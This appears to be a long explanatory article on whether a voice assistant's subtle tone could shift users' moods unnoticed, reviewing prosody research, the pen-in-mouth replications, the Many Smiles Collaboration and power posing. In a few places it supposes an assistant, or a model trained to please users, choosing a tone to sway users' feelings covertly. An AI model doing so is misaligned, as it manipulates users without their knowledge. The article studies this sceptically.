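# Can voice assistants change users' emotions through subtle tone of voice without being noticed?

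## What would it mean for a voice to change a mood unnoticed?

A voice assistant is an AI system that converses with a user in speech, whether on a phone, through a speaker at home, in a car or over a call. It can say "Your appointment has moved to Thursday at ten" in a bright, high, lively voice that makes the change sound like good news, or at least no trouble, or in a lower, slower, duller voice that makes it sound like a setback. Does the user who hears the bright version end up in a better mood than the user who hears the dull one, and could either of them say why? Psychologists have studied closely related questions since the nineteenth century, mostly with faces, postures and human voices, and their work supplies most of the concepts needed to answer this one.

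### What tone consists of

Prosody is how something is said, apart from the words: pitch, loudness, speed, rhythm, pauses and voice quality. Some of it serves meaning, such as the rising pitch at the end of a question, and some expresses emotion, such as the harsh timbre and clipped words of a threat (*Music Lessons for the Study of Affect*, 2021). Stress alone can change what a sentence implies. In an example from *Affective Prosody and Its Impact on the Neurology of Language* (2023), a speaker who stresses "I" in "I did not take the book yesterday" hints that somebody else took it. In the same way, an assistant that stresses "Thursday" corrects a user who had Friday in mind. The appointment sentence always has some prosody, and even if the assistant says it flatly, some users will hear boredom.

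Software can measure most of this from a recording. Pitch corresponds to the fundamental frequency, the rate in hertz at which the vocal folds vibrate. Loudness corresponds roughly to the energy of the sound, and timing to the length of syllables and pauses. Voice quality, or timbre, depends on how the energy is spread across frequencies. A voice sounds brighter with more energy at high frequencies and darker with less. Happy speech tends to be high-pitched and vary widely in pitch and loudness, according to *The role of the age and gender* (2024), while sad speech tends to be quiet and slow.

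Tone of voice tends to vary with emotion, but researchers have not found a fixed code linking the two. *The Sound of Emotional Prosody* (Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell, 2024) reviews nearly three decades of attempts to match emotions to acoustic measurements. One widely used set of measurements now has 88 parameters, yet the studies still disagree, and the reviewers call the idea of a separate acoustic signature for every emotion illusory. They also point out that the link between low pitch and sadness doesn't establish how much lower a voice has to be before it sounds sad. Any claim about "subtle" tone therefore needs to specify the size of the acoustic change.

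Pitch shifts are usually measured in cents. A cent is one hundredth of a semitone, the step between neighbouring piano keys. Shifting a voice by *c* cents multiplies its frequency by 2 to the power *c*/1200, so a shift of +50 cents moves a 200 Hz voice to about 206 Hz, and −70 cents moves it to about 192 Hz. Because cents measure ratios, +50 cents moves a deeper voice of 100 Hz by only about 3 Hz, but listeners hear a step of the same size.

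Those two shifts come from software that Rachman, Liuni and colleagues (2017) presented in *DAVID*. It alters the emotional colour of running speech with a delay of less than 20 milliseconds. Its "happy" setting raises the pitch by 50 cents, adds a quick swoop at the start of each utterance and brightens the sound. Its "sad" setting lowers the pitch by 70 cents and darkens the sound. The team played French, English, Swedish and Japanese listeners a neutral recording followed by the same recording, altered or not, and asked them to choose one of five labels. Listeners identified the happy version 33% of the time and the sad version 39% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The emotion was therefore audible, but most answers were wrong even though listeners could compare each version with the original.

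Most adults can reliably tell apart two notes that differ by 25 cents, so a shift of 50 cents is audible. Users miss it in ordinary use because they have nothing to compare it with. They hear the appointment sentence only once, and the pitch of any spoken sentence varies by several semitones anyway. An assistant's synthetic voice can also change the speed and overall melody of a sentence, which DAVID leaves alone because it has to keep up with a live speaker.

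### Hearing an emotion, feeling it and acting on it

Affect is how good or bad a person feels (valence) and how activated they are (arousal). A bright voice expresses positive valence and fairly high arousal, while a calm one expresses positive valence and low arousal. The dull version of the appointment sentence is low in both, and an urgent version would be high in arousal and probably negative in valence.

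A user can recognise any of these in a voice without feeling it. Music researchers have long distinguished the two. *The Emotion-to-Music Mapping Atlas (EMMA)* (2024) defines perceived emotions as those a listener thinks the music expresses, and induced emotions as those the listener feels in response. For example, people enjoy songs they perceive as sad. The atlas cites a count in which three quarters of the relevant studies had collected ratings of perceived emotion only. The distinction also applies to voices. In *The Voice of Emotion across Species*, men who listened to the calls of chimpanzees in conflict correctly judged the situation to be negative, but the calls did not make them feel worse or better.

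Still, perceiving an emotion and feeling it usually occur together. *Cerebral topographies of perceived and felt emotions* (2025) used brain imaging and found overlapping activity for the two, with additional activity in frontal regions and the thalamus for feeling. But the paper also cites earlier work in which the emotions that characters portrayed, and observers' empathic responses to them, shared only 11 to 35% of their variance with what the observers felt. So a survey in which users call an assistant's voice cheerful is weak evidence that the voice cheered them up. A user who has just lost a convenient slot may recognize the cheerfulness and find it irritating.

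Feelings also differ in how long they last. An emotion in the narrow sense has a trigger and passes, often within minutes. A mood is more diffuse, can last for hours or days, may have no obvious trigger, and can outlast whatever started it. An experimenter who asks people how they feel right after playing a recording measures a passing feeling. To show that the bright version of the appointment sentence changed their mood, the experimenter would have to ask again hours later.

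A change in users' decisions doesn't establish that their moods changed. Suppose more users accept the Thursday slot when the assistant sounds bright. They may have felt better and so been more agreeable, or the voice may have sounded more competent or trustworthy without affecting their feelings. Rachman and colleagues concede this ambiguity for their own tool, since other experiments have found that a pitch shift alters how dominant or trustworthy a speaker seems. Nor does a change in mood establish that a decision changed, since a user can feel slightly better and still ask for another day.

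### Ways of not noticing

"Without noticing" can mean several things. A user may not hear that the assistant's voice is brighter than usual. Or they may hear it but assume the assistant always talks that way, and not suspect that a designer, or a model trained to please users, selected the tone for its effect. A user may even know that companies tune these voices and still attribute their good mood to something else, such as the weather.

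Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made similar distinctions in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a classic review of how poorly people report on their own mental processes. They wrote that people are sometimes unaware of a stimulus that influenced them, of its effect on their response, or of the response itself. For example, a user whose mood has lifted a little may not have noticed the change. Their list does not include whether people suspect a purpose behind the stimulus. This matters for a commercial product because a voice that a company has tuned to keep people talking may sound the same as a cheerful stranger on the phone.

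These forms of unawareness do not always occur together. Goupil, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Vocal signals only impact speakers' own emotions when they are self-attributed*, secretly altered the sound of people's own voices as they spoke and questioned them afterwards. By the experimenter's scoring, 14 of the 48 participants had noticed that their voice was sometimes higher or lower. Only 2 said that the experimenters had manipulated it on purpose. The scale ran from "you intentionally manipulated my voice" to "my voice was absolutely fine", so it covered both hearing a change and suspecting manipulation, which many studies do not. It had no step for participants who thought that the sound of their voice had influenced their answers.

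Studies often test only one of these things, usually whether people heard the change, and then describe the influence as unnoticed or covert. It matters which one was tested, because someone who never heard the brightness in the voice cannot discount it, while someone who heard it but didn't connect it with their feeling might discount it once another person pointed out the connection.

### Two routes from a voice to a feeling

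The experiments that bear on the question fall into two families, which rest on different ideas about where feelings come from.

One family concerns feedback from a person's own body. William James argued in *What is an Emotion?* (1884) that the body reacts directly to what a person perceives, and that the feeling of those bodily changes is the emotion. This reverses the common view that people cry because they are sad. In James's words, "we feel sorry because we cry". If he is right, putting the body into the state that belongs to an emotion should produce some of that emotion. Changes in the voice are among these bodily changes. James wrote in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that fear shows in the voice even when a person suppresses every other sign.

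Self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem developed in the 1960s and 1970s, leads to a similar prediction for a different reason. Bem proposed that people partly infer their own attitudes and feelings from their behaviour, much as an outside observer would, especially when inner cues are weak. A woman who hears herself speaking brightly about the new appointment may conclude that she doesn't mind it. The two theories differ when people know that something external has caused their behaviour. In James's account, the feeling comes from the bodily sensation itself, so a forced smile might still have some effect. In Bem's, a person who knows the smile is forced has no reason to infer happiness from it.

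Emotional contagion means coming to feel an emotion that someone else expresses. Researchers have proposed two main mechanisms. Listeners may automatically copy the speaker's expression, with a faint smile or a livelier tone, and then feel what they are expressing. Or they may reason, more or less consciously, from the speaker's emotion to their own situation. For example, if the assistant sounds relaxed about an upcoming event, a user may conclude that there is probably nothing to worry about.

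Evidence about feedback from a person's own body does not automatically apply to a voice assistant, because the assistant's voice is not the user's. In an experiment by Goupil and colleagues, hearing their own voice altered to sound happier led people to expect more positive feelings in imagined situations, but only if they had not detected the alteration. The researchers conclude that vocal signals directly affect a speaker's feelings only when the speaker takes them to be their own. No user takes the assistant's voice for their own, so the bright version of the appointment sentence should not affect the user's mood by this route.

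That inference has limits. Only 17 people in the experiment consciously detected the alteration, and most of them reported only that the voice was sometimes higher or lower. They may have disregarded what they heard because it sounded wrong, whether or not they still took the voice for their own. A user listening to an assistant that sounds as it usually does would not have that reason to disregard it. The experiment does not support the idea that an assistant's tone changes moods, but it does not show that contagion fails either.

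The routes join if contagion works by copying, because the user would first copy the assistant's tone, and feedback from the user's own face and voice would then change how the user feels. The experiments on smiling and on altered self-voice test that second step. The effect would weaken at each step. In the simplest model, if the assistant's tone correlates at 0.3 with the user's expression, and the user's expression at 0.3 with the user's feeling, then the tone correlates with the feeling at only 0.09.

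### How to read the experiments

Studies in this area often report an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If mood ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20, and users who heard the bright sentence average 10 points higher than users who heard the dull one, then *d* is 0.5. Goupil and colleagues found that people's unaltered voices were lower in pitch when they reported negative feelings than when they reported positive ones, with *d* = 0.44.

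Smaller effects take larger studies to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the conventional significance threshold, an experimenter comparing two groups needs about 64 people per group if *d* is 0.5, and about 1,570 per group if *d* is 0.1. A study of 50 people that finds no effect is therefore only weak evidence against the small effects one would expect from a subtle change of tone.

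A Bayes factor helps to distinguish "no effect" from "too little data". It is the number of times more likely the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. A value of 10 is evidence for an effect, a value of one tenth is evidence against one, and a value near 1 is little evidence either way. The result depends on how large an effect the researchers assumed, so that assumption is worth checking.

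Demand characteristics are cues that let participants guess what the researchers expect to find, which may influence their answers. Someone who hears a very cheerful voice and is then asked "How cheerful do you feel?" can guess the answer the researchers hope for and may give it out of politeness. This is one reason researchers in this field like covert manipulations, apart from any interest in unawareness itself.

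Preregistration means that researchers publish their hypothesis, sample size and analysis plan before they collect data. Without it, they can measure several kinds of feeling in several subgroups and report only the comparisons that were statistically significant. Even if no real effects exist, twenty independent tests at the usual 5% threshold will produce at least one significant result about 64% of the time.

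In a multi-laboratory replication, many teams run an experiment using the same protocol and pool their results. This gives a much larger sample and shows whether the effect depended on one group's methods or participants. One such project did not find the original effect when it repeated the best-known test of James's idea, in which people rated cartoons while a pen held in the mouth pushed the face towards a smile or away from one.

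## Does a smile people do not know they are making change how they feel?

The psychologists Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Sabine Stepper published the pen test in 1988 as *Inhibiting and Facilitating Conditions of the Human Smile*. They wanted to make people smile without knowing it, and then see whether they enjoyed cartoons more. Among experiments on faces, this is the closest to an assistant brightening its tone without the user noticing, although it changes the person's own expression rather than a voice they hear.

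Facial feedback is the influence of people's facial expressions on their feelings. Earlier experimenters had often studied it by telling people to smile or frown and then asking how they felt. Participants could easily guess what answer the experimenter hoped for, and even a sincere answer was consistent with both James's account and Bem's. People who don't know they are smiling can't adjust their answers to please the experimenter or infer their feelings from the smile.

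### The pen experiment

The 92 participants in the first experiment thought they were helping to find out how well people can do tasks with parts of the body they don't normally use, as injured people often have to. Some gripped a pen between their teeth, which uses the muscle that lifts the corners of the mouth in a smile. Others held it with pursed lips, which makes smiling difficult. A third group used the hand they don't normally write with. They all used the pen to rate how funny some cartoons were, from 0 to 9. The average rating was 5.14 with the pen in the teeth and 4.32 with the pen in the lips. The average for the group using their hands was in between.

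In a second experiment, with 83 people, Strack's team asked separately how funny the cartoons were and how amused people felt. *Facial Feedback Hypothesis*, by Reitmayer, Arriaga and Zachou, reports that the pen affected only how amused people felt. Hearing cheerfulness in a voice differs from feeling cheerful in the same way.

The result became a textbook example of the body shaping emotion, and other researchers had cited it 1,370 times by May 2016. But with about 30 people per condition and the usual spread of ratings, the margin of error is roughly as large as the difference between conditions. The participants knew where the pen was, but presumably didn't realise that it had made them smile.

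### Seventeen laboratories and a camera

Strack himself volunteered the study for replication and supplied the original materials. Wagenmakers, Beek and colleagues (2016), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the first experiment in 17 laboratories in eight countries, following one preregistered protocol. Participants held the pen in their mouths while they connected numbers with lines, underlined vowels and then rated how amused they felt by four cartoons. The laboratories tested 2,533 people and excluded about a quarter of them, for reasons such as holding the pen wrongly, not understanding the cartoons or guessing the study's purpose.

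Among the 1,894 participants who remained, those who held the pen in their teeth rated their amusement an average of 0.03 points higher than those who held it in their lips (95% interval −0.11 to 0.16). The top of that interval is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Nine of the 17 laboratories found a difference in the predicted direction, about as many as expected by chance, and the largest difference was 0.36 points, less than half the original figure. All 17 Bayes factors favoured the hypothesis of no effect, 13 of them by more than three to one.

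Strack published a reply the same year, which two of the replicators answer point by point in the blog post *Musings on Preregistration* on Bayesian Spectacles. Strack objected, among other things, that most laboratories had recruited psychology students, who might know the experiment from their textbooks. In the 14 laboratories that did so, the average effect was *d* = −0.03, and in the other three it was 0.16. The two replicators reply that Strack picked out this comparison after seeing the data. His explanation would also require that students who said they didn't know about the effect did know about it, and that this knowledge cancelled the effect. That seems unlikely, since people who know what an experimenter hopes to find usually respond in ways that support it.

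Strack's other main objection, which has lasted longer, was to the use of a video camera. The replicators had pointed one at each participant to check the position of the pen, as an expert on facial expression had urged, but the 1988 experiment had no camera. According to Strack, a camera makes people self-conscious, and this may interfere with what they feel.

In *When Both the Original Study and Its Failed Replication Are Correct*, Noah, Schul and Mayo (2018) tested the idea with 200 people in Israel. They used the replicators' procedure with new cartoons in Hebrew, and put a camera in front of half the participants, who thought it was recording, though it was not. Without the camera, amusement averaged 5.75 with the pen in the teeth and 4.92 with the pen in the lips, almost exactly the original difference, with a Bayes factor of 8.66 for an effect. With the camera, the averages were 5.21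 and 5.15, and the Bayes factor was 0.36.

The evidence that a camera removes the effect is thin, although the pattern looks like support for Strack. The claim depends on the difference between the results with and without a camera, and the test of that difference gave a one-tailed *p* of 0.051 and a Bayes factor of about 2. After exclusions, Noah and colleagues had 40 to 43 people in each of the four groups, and they acknowledge that they would have needed more than 120. The replicators point out that a conventional two-tailed version of the preregistered test was not significant. They also object to calling the Bayes factor of 8.66 highly diagnostic, since it would still leave someone who began at even odds with a one in ten chance of no effect.

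Later evidence on how being observed changes the effect is mixed. *Facial feedback on the perception and memory for emotional faces* reports that Marsh (2018) ran the pen task with undergraduates and no camera, and found a significant difference in how funny they thought cartoons were. In contrast, *An Audience Facilitates Facial Feedback* (2024) proposes that company strengthens the effect. In an exploratory comparison of experiments that posed people's faces without mentioning emotion, the effect was medium-sized in those with a social setting, such as an experimenter in the room, and small in those without one. Awareness of a camera seemed to strengthen the effect in company and weaken it otherwise. This explanation is flexible enough to fit most past results, so testing it requires an experiment that deliberately varies company and cameras, with far more people than Noah and colleagues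 had.

### What the wider literature contributes

In 2019 Nicholas Coles and colleagues pooled 286 effects from 137 studies of facial feedback, which had used many methods besides the pen, and found an average *d* of about 0.2. In *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis* (2022), Coles, March and colleagues describe the pooled effect as small but highly varied. The effect appeared whether or not the researchers had openly filmed people, which counts against the camera explanation. The 2019 analysis found no significant sign that journals had favoured positive results. But Coles and colleagues warn that tests for such bias often miss it, and that poor studies could have inflated the average.

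A recent review of related research gives a reason to take that warning seriously. In *Studies reporting bodily feedback effects on motivation have poor evidentiary value*, Azaad (2026) examined experiments that measured people's motivation after they leaned forward, reclined or put on a determined face. Azaad used a z-curve, which estimates from the strength of published significant results how many would be significant again if someone repeated the studies exactly. For 51 results from 18 articles, the estimate was about one in five. Azaad left out studies of ordinary good and bad feelings, so the figure doesn't apply to smiling. But the problems Azaad describes were common in psychology at the time, including measuring motivation in several ways and giving little weight to the measures that showed no effect.

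Azaad also criticises the habit of explaining failed replications by details that nobody had thought important beforehand. Under recent guidelines for replicating this kind of work, researchers should consider even the surroundings on the way to the laboratory. If an effect were that sensitive to its surroundings, it would be hard to produce on purpose through a phone in a kitchen or a car.

### The Many Smiles Collaboration

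To resolve the dispute, Coles and colleagues brought together supporters of facial feedback, critics and people with no firm view in a group called the Many Smiles Collaboration. Strack was a member. The group agreed in advance on what would count as a good test, preregistered it, and collected data online from 3,878 people in 19 countries.

Participants thought the study was about how movement and distraction affect mental arithmetic. Each did four short tasks, with a sum to solve after each one. Two were fillers, such as tapping a leg with a finger. In the other two, participants held a happy and a neutral expression for five seconds each, in random order. The researchers assigned everyone to one of three ways of doing this:

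- In the mimicry task, participants saw photographs of smiling actors and copied them, or kept a blank face.
- In the voluntary movement task, they followed instructions to raise the corners of their lips and their cheeks, or kept a blank face.
- In the pen task, they held a pen in their teeth or in their lips, after watching a video on how to do it.

Half the participants also looked at pleasant photographs, such as kittens or flowers, while they held the expression. After each task, everyone rated how much happiness, satisfaction, liking and enjoyment they had felt, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (an extreme amount). They also answered questions about anger, tiredness and confusion, which helped disguise the study's purpose. The researchers did not film the participants.

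At the end, participants wrote down what they thought the study was about. Two coders who didn't know the results scored each answer for awareness of the real hypothesis. The main analysis included only people whom both coders judged completely unaware, which excluded 46% of the sample. After other exclusions, such as for failed attention checks, 1,504 people remained.

Happiness averaged 0.31 points higher after the happy pose than after the neutral one across the three tasks, with a Bayes factor between 61 and 103 depending on the assumed effect size. But the difference varied sharply between tasks, as these figures from Coles and colleagues show.

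| Task | Happy minus neutral pose (95% interval) | Bayes factor for an effect | Happy pose minus filler task, without photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry | 0.49 (0.36 to 0.61) | over 100 | 0.48 |
| Voluntary movement | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.56) | 25 to 39 | 0.20 |
| Pen | 0.04 (−0.07 to 0.15) | 0.11 to 0.17 | −0.15 |

The data from the pen task were six to nine times more likely if the pen had no effect than if it had one. The sample was large, 606 people after exclusions, so too little data doesn't explain the result. Defenders of the 1988 experiment can point to differences in this study: people took part at home, held the pen for only five seconds, put it down before rating their feelings, and rated happiness rather than amusement.

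The comparison with the filler tasks tests whether smiling raised happiness or sitting with a blank face lowered it. Mimicry raised happiness as much relative to the filler tasks as it did relative to the blank face, but the gain from voluntary movement was only about half as large against the filler tasks, so boredom with the blank face may account for some of the 0.40. People with a pen in their teeth were slightly less happy than after tapping a leg. They also reported a little more anger and anxiety than the other two groups, though further analyses gave no sign that this masked an effect.

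Even the larger gains are modest. A difference of 0.49 is about 0.3 standard deviations, and moved people from around 2 to somewhat under 3 on the seven-point scale. The pleasant photographs raised happiness by 0.30. Coles and colleagues note that no serious treatment for low mood is based on pleasant pictures, such as photographs of kittens, and many of them, though not all, doubt that smiling exercises will work better.

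### Awareness and the size of the effect

The effect of posing was larger among people who were more aware of the hypothesis. Some of them may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, or people who had connected smiling with happiness may have paid more attention to a real feeling. Strack and his colleagues designed the pen task to hide its purpose, and the pen group was the least aware of the three and showed the smallest effect.

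When the researchers relaxed their criteria for inclusion, the pen effect rose to 0.14 points (95% interval 0.07 to 0.21), with a Bayes factor above 100, which on its face is strong evidence that the pen does something. The relaxed criteria also included people who had some idea of what the study was about, so the figure can't be taken as the effect of a smile that nobody suspected. The researchers had stated in advance that they would treat such an analysis as a less stringent test. They had adopted the strict criteria because a pilot study failed to show the pen effect, presumably hoping that cleaner data would reveal it.

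The strict criteria, which drop everyone with any suspicion of the study's purpose, could also bias the estimate by removing the people on whom the pen worked best. Participants described the purpose only after they had done the tasks, so someone whose mood lifted noticeably while holding the pen might have guessed the hypothesis from that. The true figure for the pen may therefore lie between 0.04 and 0.14. On a scale with a standard deviation of about 1.4, that is a *d* of 0.03 to 0.1, and an experiment comparing two separate groups would need well over a thousand people in each to detect it reliably.

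### Why the pen did less than a deliberate smile

Coles and colleagues consider several explanations, and they have different implications for a tone of voice that users don't notice.

People may infer that they are happy from noticing that they are smiling. Someone copying a photograph of a grin knows what the expression means, but someone biting a pen has no such cue. If smiling affects mood mainly through this inference, it should have less effect the less aware people are of doing it. In support of this, when participants repeated their pose afterwards and rated how much it felt like expressing happiness, the average was 2.98 out of 7 for the pen, 4.15 for mimicry and 3.91 for voluntary movement. The effect on happiness was also larger among people who gave higher ratings. However, it was no larger among people who said they were generally attentive to their bodies, who might be expected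 to notice a smile more readily.

Alternatively, the pen may produce a poor smile. A full smile also involves the muscle around the eyes, which the pen may not engage, and gripping a pen uses muscles for biting, which have nothing to do with happiness. If so, a better covert smile might still work. The ratings of how genuine the pose felt fit this explanation equally well, but another result fits it less well. The researchers designed the voluntary movement task to produce a less natural smile than mimicry, yet the two tasks did not differ reliably in their effect.

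Electrical stimulation can partly separate these explanations, because it moves chosen muscles without a pen or any effort from the person. In *Smiling and Frowning Induced by Facial Neuromuscular Electrical Stimulation*, Efthimiou, Baker and colleagues (2024) told 58 people that the study was about the comfort of different currents, then attached electrodes to their faces. Each five-second current stimulated either the muscle that lifts the corners of the mouth or one that pulls them down. At full strength it was just enough to move the muscle visibly, and at half strength people felt only a tingle. People reported more positive feelings after full-strength stimulation of the smiling muscle than of the frowning one, even after the researchers allowed for discomfort. The difference was larger when people saw pictures that matched the expression.

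This result favours James over Bem, since the participants knew that a current was moving their mouths. A webcam also filmed their faces throughout, so a camera does not always abolish facial feedback. But only the purpose of the experiment was hidden. Participants could feel their mouths move, and they rated their emotions after each of about 70 trials, so they had many chances to guess that purpose. *Smiling muscle stimulation alters neural processing during emotional face comparison* (Baker, Lisi and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiment with this technique, but it concerns how people perceive emotion in other faces and does not show whether the stimulation makes anyone happier.

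### Feeling it without believing in it

People told to smile could in principle report feeling happier out of politeness to the experimenter, since even a good cover story may not hide why they were asked to copy a grin. Coles and a different group of colleagues tested this in six experiments, published in 2023, with 995 people in 29 countries. They varied what they told participants about the hypothesis and asked them what they believed about posing and emotion. The size of the effect varied with both, but people who were told that expressions do not influence emotions still reported it, as did people who believed this themselves.

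This is the best evidence that facial feedback is more than an artefact of helpful participants. These people knew they were smiling and denied that it could affect them, yet their reported feelings shifted. In Nisbett and Wilson's terms, they were aware of the stimulus but unaware of its effect. The evidence is much weaker from the pen experiments, which tried to hide the smile itself. By analogy, a user who hears that an assistant sounds cheerful and thinks nothing of it may be easier to influence than one whose assistant's voice is brightened too slightly to hear.

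The change in feeling is also brief. Söderkvist, Ohlén and Dimberg (2017), in *How the Experience of Emotion is Modulated by Facial Feedback*, had people smile or frown on instruction while they looked at pleasant and unpleasant pictures. Participants found the pictures more pleasant while smiling, but the difference had gone after five minutes and was still absent a day later. In a second experiment, expressions weakened people's reactions when they clashed with the picture, but did not strengthen them when they matched. That conflicts with what Efthimiou and colleagues found for matching pictures, and with the gains that Coles and colleagues found without pictures. All these experiments measured momentary feelings, and none showed a lasting change in mood.

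A voice assistant might change a user's mood if the user copies the cheerfulness in its voice and then feels it. These results set a rough limit on the second step. A full smile, made on purpose and held for five seconds, raised happiness by about 0.3 standard deviations, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15 between expression and feeling. That is half the 0.3 used earlier to illustrate how influence fades from step to step. If the assistant's tone correlates at 0.3 with the user's expression, it would correlate at less than 0.05 with the user's feeling. A smile copied unknowingly from a voice would probably be fainter than the deliberate one, and its effect might be closer to that of the pen.

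## Does posture change how people feel?

If holding a smile for five seconds can shift a feeling by about 0.3 standard deviations, holding the whole body in a pose for a minute or more might shift it further. Psychologists were comparing stooped and upright postures by the early 1980s, but the topic became famous in 2010 because of a small study of "power poses", which are expansive poses that take up space and keep the limbs open. The study suggested that these poses change people's hormones and decisions as well as their feelings. Later teams measured the same three kinds of outcome, so we can compare what people say they feel with what they do.

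### The original experiment

In *Power Posing*, Carney, Cuddy and Yap (2010) told 42 people that the study was about how the position of heart electrodes affects a recording. An experimenter attached the electrodes, moved each person's arms and legs into a pose and left the room. One group held two expansive poses for a minute each, such as leaning back with their feet on a desk. The other group held two contractive poses, with arms and legs drawn in.

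Participants then had $2 to keep or bet on a die roll, with an even chance of doubling it. Nineteen of the 22 people who had held expansive poses gambled, compared with 12 of the 20 who had held contractive ones. Everyone also rated how "powerful" and "in charge" they felt, from 1 to 4. The average was 2.57 after expansive poses and 1.83 after contractive ones, a *d* of about 0.9. In saliva samples, testosterone, a hormone linked to dominance, rose after expansive poses and fell after contractive ones, while cortisol, a stress hormone, did the opposite. Carney and colleagues suggested that people could use expansive poses to prepare for job interviews or public speaking, and that over time such small changes of posture might improve their health.

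The gambling result was fragile. Each person made a single choice, and if one more person in the expansive group had kept the money, the *p*-value would have risen from about 0.05 to about 0.12.

### A larger replication and a change of mind

*Assessing the Robustness of Power Posing* (Ranehill et al., 2015) tested 200 people, enough to detect an effect as large as the original study's more than 95% of the time. Participants read their instructions on a computer, so the experimenter did not know which pose each person was holding and could not treat the groups differently. Participants held each pose for three minutes, instead of one minute as in the original study.

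People in the expansive group again said they felt more powerful, but the difference was only 0.245 points on a four-point scale (95% interval 0.04 to 0.45), a *d* of 0.34. The groups did not differ significantly in testosterone, cortisol, gambling or willingness to compete for money. The slight differences in testosterone and gambling for gains were in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

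A reviewer suggested that holding a pose for three minutes might have been uncomfortable enough to cancel the benefits, so Ranehill and colleagues reanalysed only the people who had found the poses comfortable. The results hardly changed. The consent form is a difference that is harder to dismiss. It told participants that the study was about whether physical position influences hormones and behaviour, though not in which direction, whereas the 2010 study used a cover story. Knowing this might conceivably have suppressed the effects on hormones and gambling. That knowledge also casts doubt on the one effect that did replicate, since people who know a study is about posture can easily guess why they are being asked how powerful they feel.

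In late September 2016 Carney, the first author of the original study, posted a statement withdrawing her support. She wrote, "I do not believe that 'power pose' effects are real" (reproduced in Decision Science News' *Power pose co-author*). She told Retraction Watch, in *Yes, "power pose" study is flawed, but shouldn't be retracted* (2016), that the team had done the work in good faith. According to the statement, the team tested people in batches of about 25, 10, 7 and 5 and checked the gambling result along the way, which roughly doubles the risk of a false positive. They also asked many questions about power and reported the ones that "worked", and the experimenters knew the hypothesis. The hormone result might have come from the gambling rather than the pose, because participants learned at once whether they had won, and winning can raise testosterone.

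Her co-author Amy Cuddy disagrees with the verdict. In *The State of the Science*, Cuddy accepts that the hormone results did not replicate and the gambling result has not replicated consistently. But she points out that a pooled analysis of six preregistered studies, some of them by sceptics, found a reliable effect on how powerful people feel. She adds that Carney co-authored a 2017 paper acknowledging this effect. The 2016 statement is therefore too sweeping if it covers how people say they feel.

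### The dispute over the published results

In 2015, Carney, Cuddy and Yap answered the failed replication with a list of 33 studies that supported effects of posture. Simmons and Simonsohn (2017), in *Power Posing: P-Curving the Evidence*, asked whether selective reporting alone could have produced such a list. Their method, the p-curve, uses only statistically significant results. The *p*-values of those results should cluster near zero if an effect exists and spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 if it doesn't.

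The list yielded 24 usable results, of which 10 had *p*-values below 0.025. An even spread would give 12. Simmons and Simonsohn estimated that if other researchers repeated the same studies, about 5% would be significant, the rate expected if there were no effect. The upper limit of the 90% interval was 14%. They could not rule out effects too small for such studies to detect.

Their main analysis left out reports of feeling powerful, which they treated as a check that the poses had worked, as Carney and Cuddy had done in a 2015 paper. A separate p-curve of seven such reports pointed towards a real effect but just missed significance on the main test.

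Cuddy and two colleagues responded in 2018 with a p-curve analysis of 55 studies. They found evidence that posture affects felt power, and emotions and self-evaluation more broadly, but no evidence that it affects behaviour or hormones. They now treated felt power as an outcome in its own right and, according to the British Psychological Society, argued that even a passing feeling of power can have lasting consequences.

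Some of the evidence on emotions was poor. *Outliers* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2017) examined the four most extreme results in the new analysis. In one study, happiness seemed to fall by about 24 points on a 24-point scale, which would require everyone to go from perfectly happy to perfectly miserable. Another study compared how well people could resist a push on the arm when standing straight and when slouching, which is a matter of mechanics. All four results belonged to the group on emotions and self-evaluation, so the criticism matters less for the finding on felt power.

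The two sides agree more than the tone of their dispute suggests. Simmons and his colleagues accept that several studies have replicated the effect on felt power, and Cuddy's own analysis did not support the effects on behaviour. They disagree about what people's reports of feeling powerful mean. Simmons and Simonsohn give the example of someone who slouches for two minutes and then rates how powerful they feel. That person may give the answer the experimenter seems to expect, or may rate how powerful the pose is. Lakens (2026), a methodologist assessing Cuddy's latest defence of the research, says researchers are still debating how much of the effect comes from people giving the answers they think are expected.

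The same confusion could arise with voices. If users are asked how cheerful they feel just after hearing a bright voice, they may partly rate the voice rather than their own mood.

### Do expansive poses lift people, or do slumped ones lower them?

*Dominance and prestige* (Körner et al., 2022), one of two large meta-analyses published that year, combined 313 effects from 88 studies with 9,779 participants. The studies compared expansive with contractive poses and upright with slumped postures, and the average effect was a Hedges' *g* of 0.35 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.42). Hedges' *g* is *d* with a small correction for sample size. According to *If you stand like Wonder Woman or Superman, will you feel stronger?*, an article in The Conversation by members of the team, more than a quarter of the effects came from unpublished studies, which reduces the risk that the meta-analysis included only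 studies that found an effect.

The average hides large differences between outcomes. People reliably reported feeling somewhat more confident, powerful and positive. Körner and Schütz write that the effect on behaviour, such as persistence or risk-taking, "almost disappeared" once they allowed for publication bias. They found hardly any effect on hormones, blood pressure or heart rate. Cuddy argues that commercial tests of hormones in saliva are so unreliable that neither the original result nor the failed replications can settle the matter. She may be right about hormones, but unreliable saliva tests would not explain why there was hardly any effect on heart rate.

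Most of these studies compared an expansive pose with a contractive one and had no neutral pose. Credé (2019) objected in *A Negative Effect of a Contractive Pose is not Evidence* that such a study cannot show that power poses help anyone, because the whole difference may come from people feeling worse when they hunch.

*Expansive and Contractive Postures and Movement* (Elkjær et al., 2022) reviewed 73 studies and compared both kinds of posture with neutral ones. Contractive and neutral postures differed by *g* = 0.45, while expansive and neutral postures differed by only 0.06. These figures suggest that slumping has a negative effect, but that spreading out has almost no benefit for someone already sitting normally. Cuddy calls this a refinement of the theory, but it weakens the case for her original advice to strike an expansive pose before an interview.

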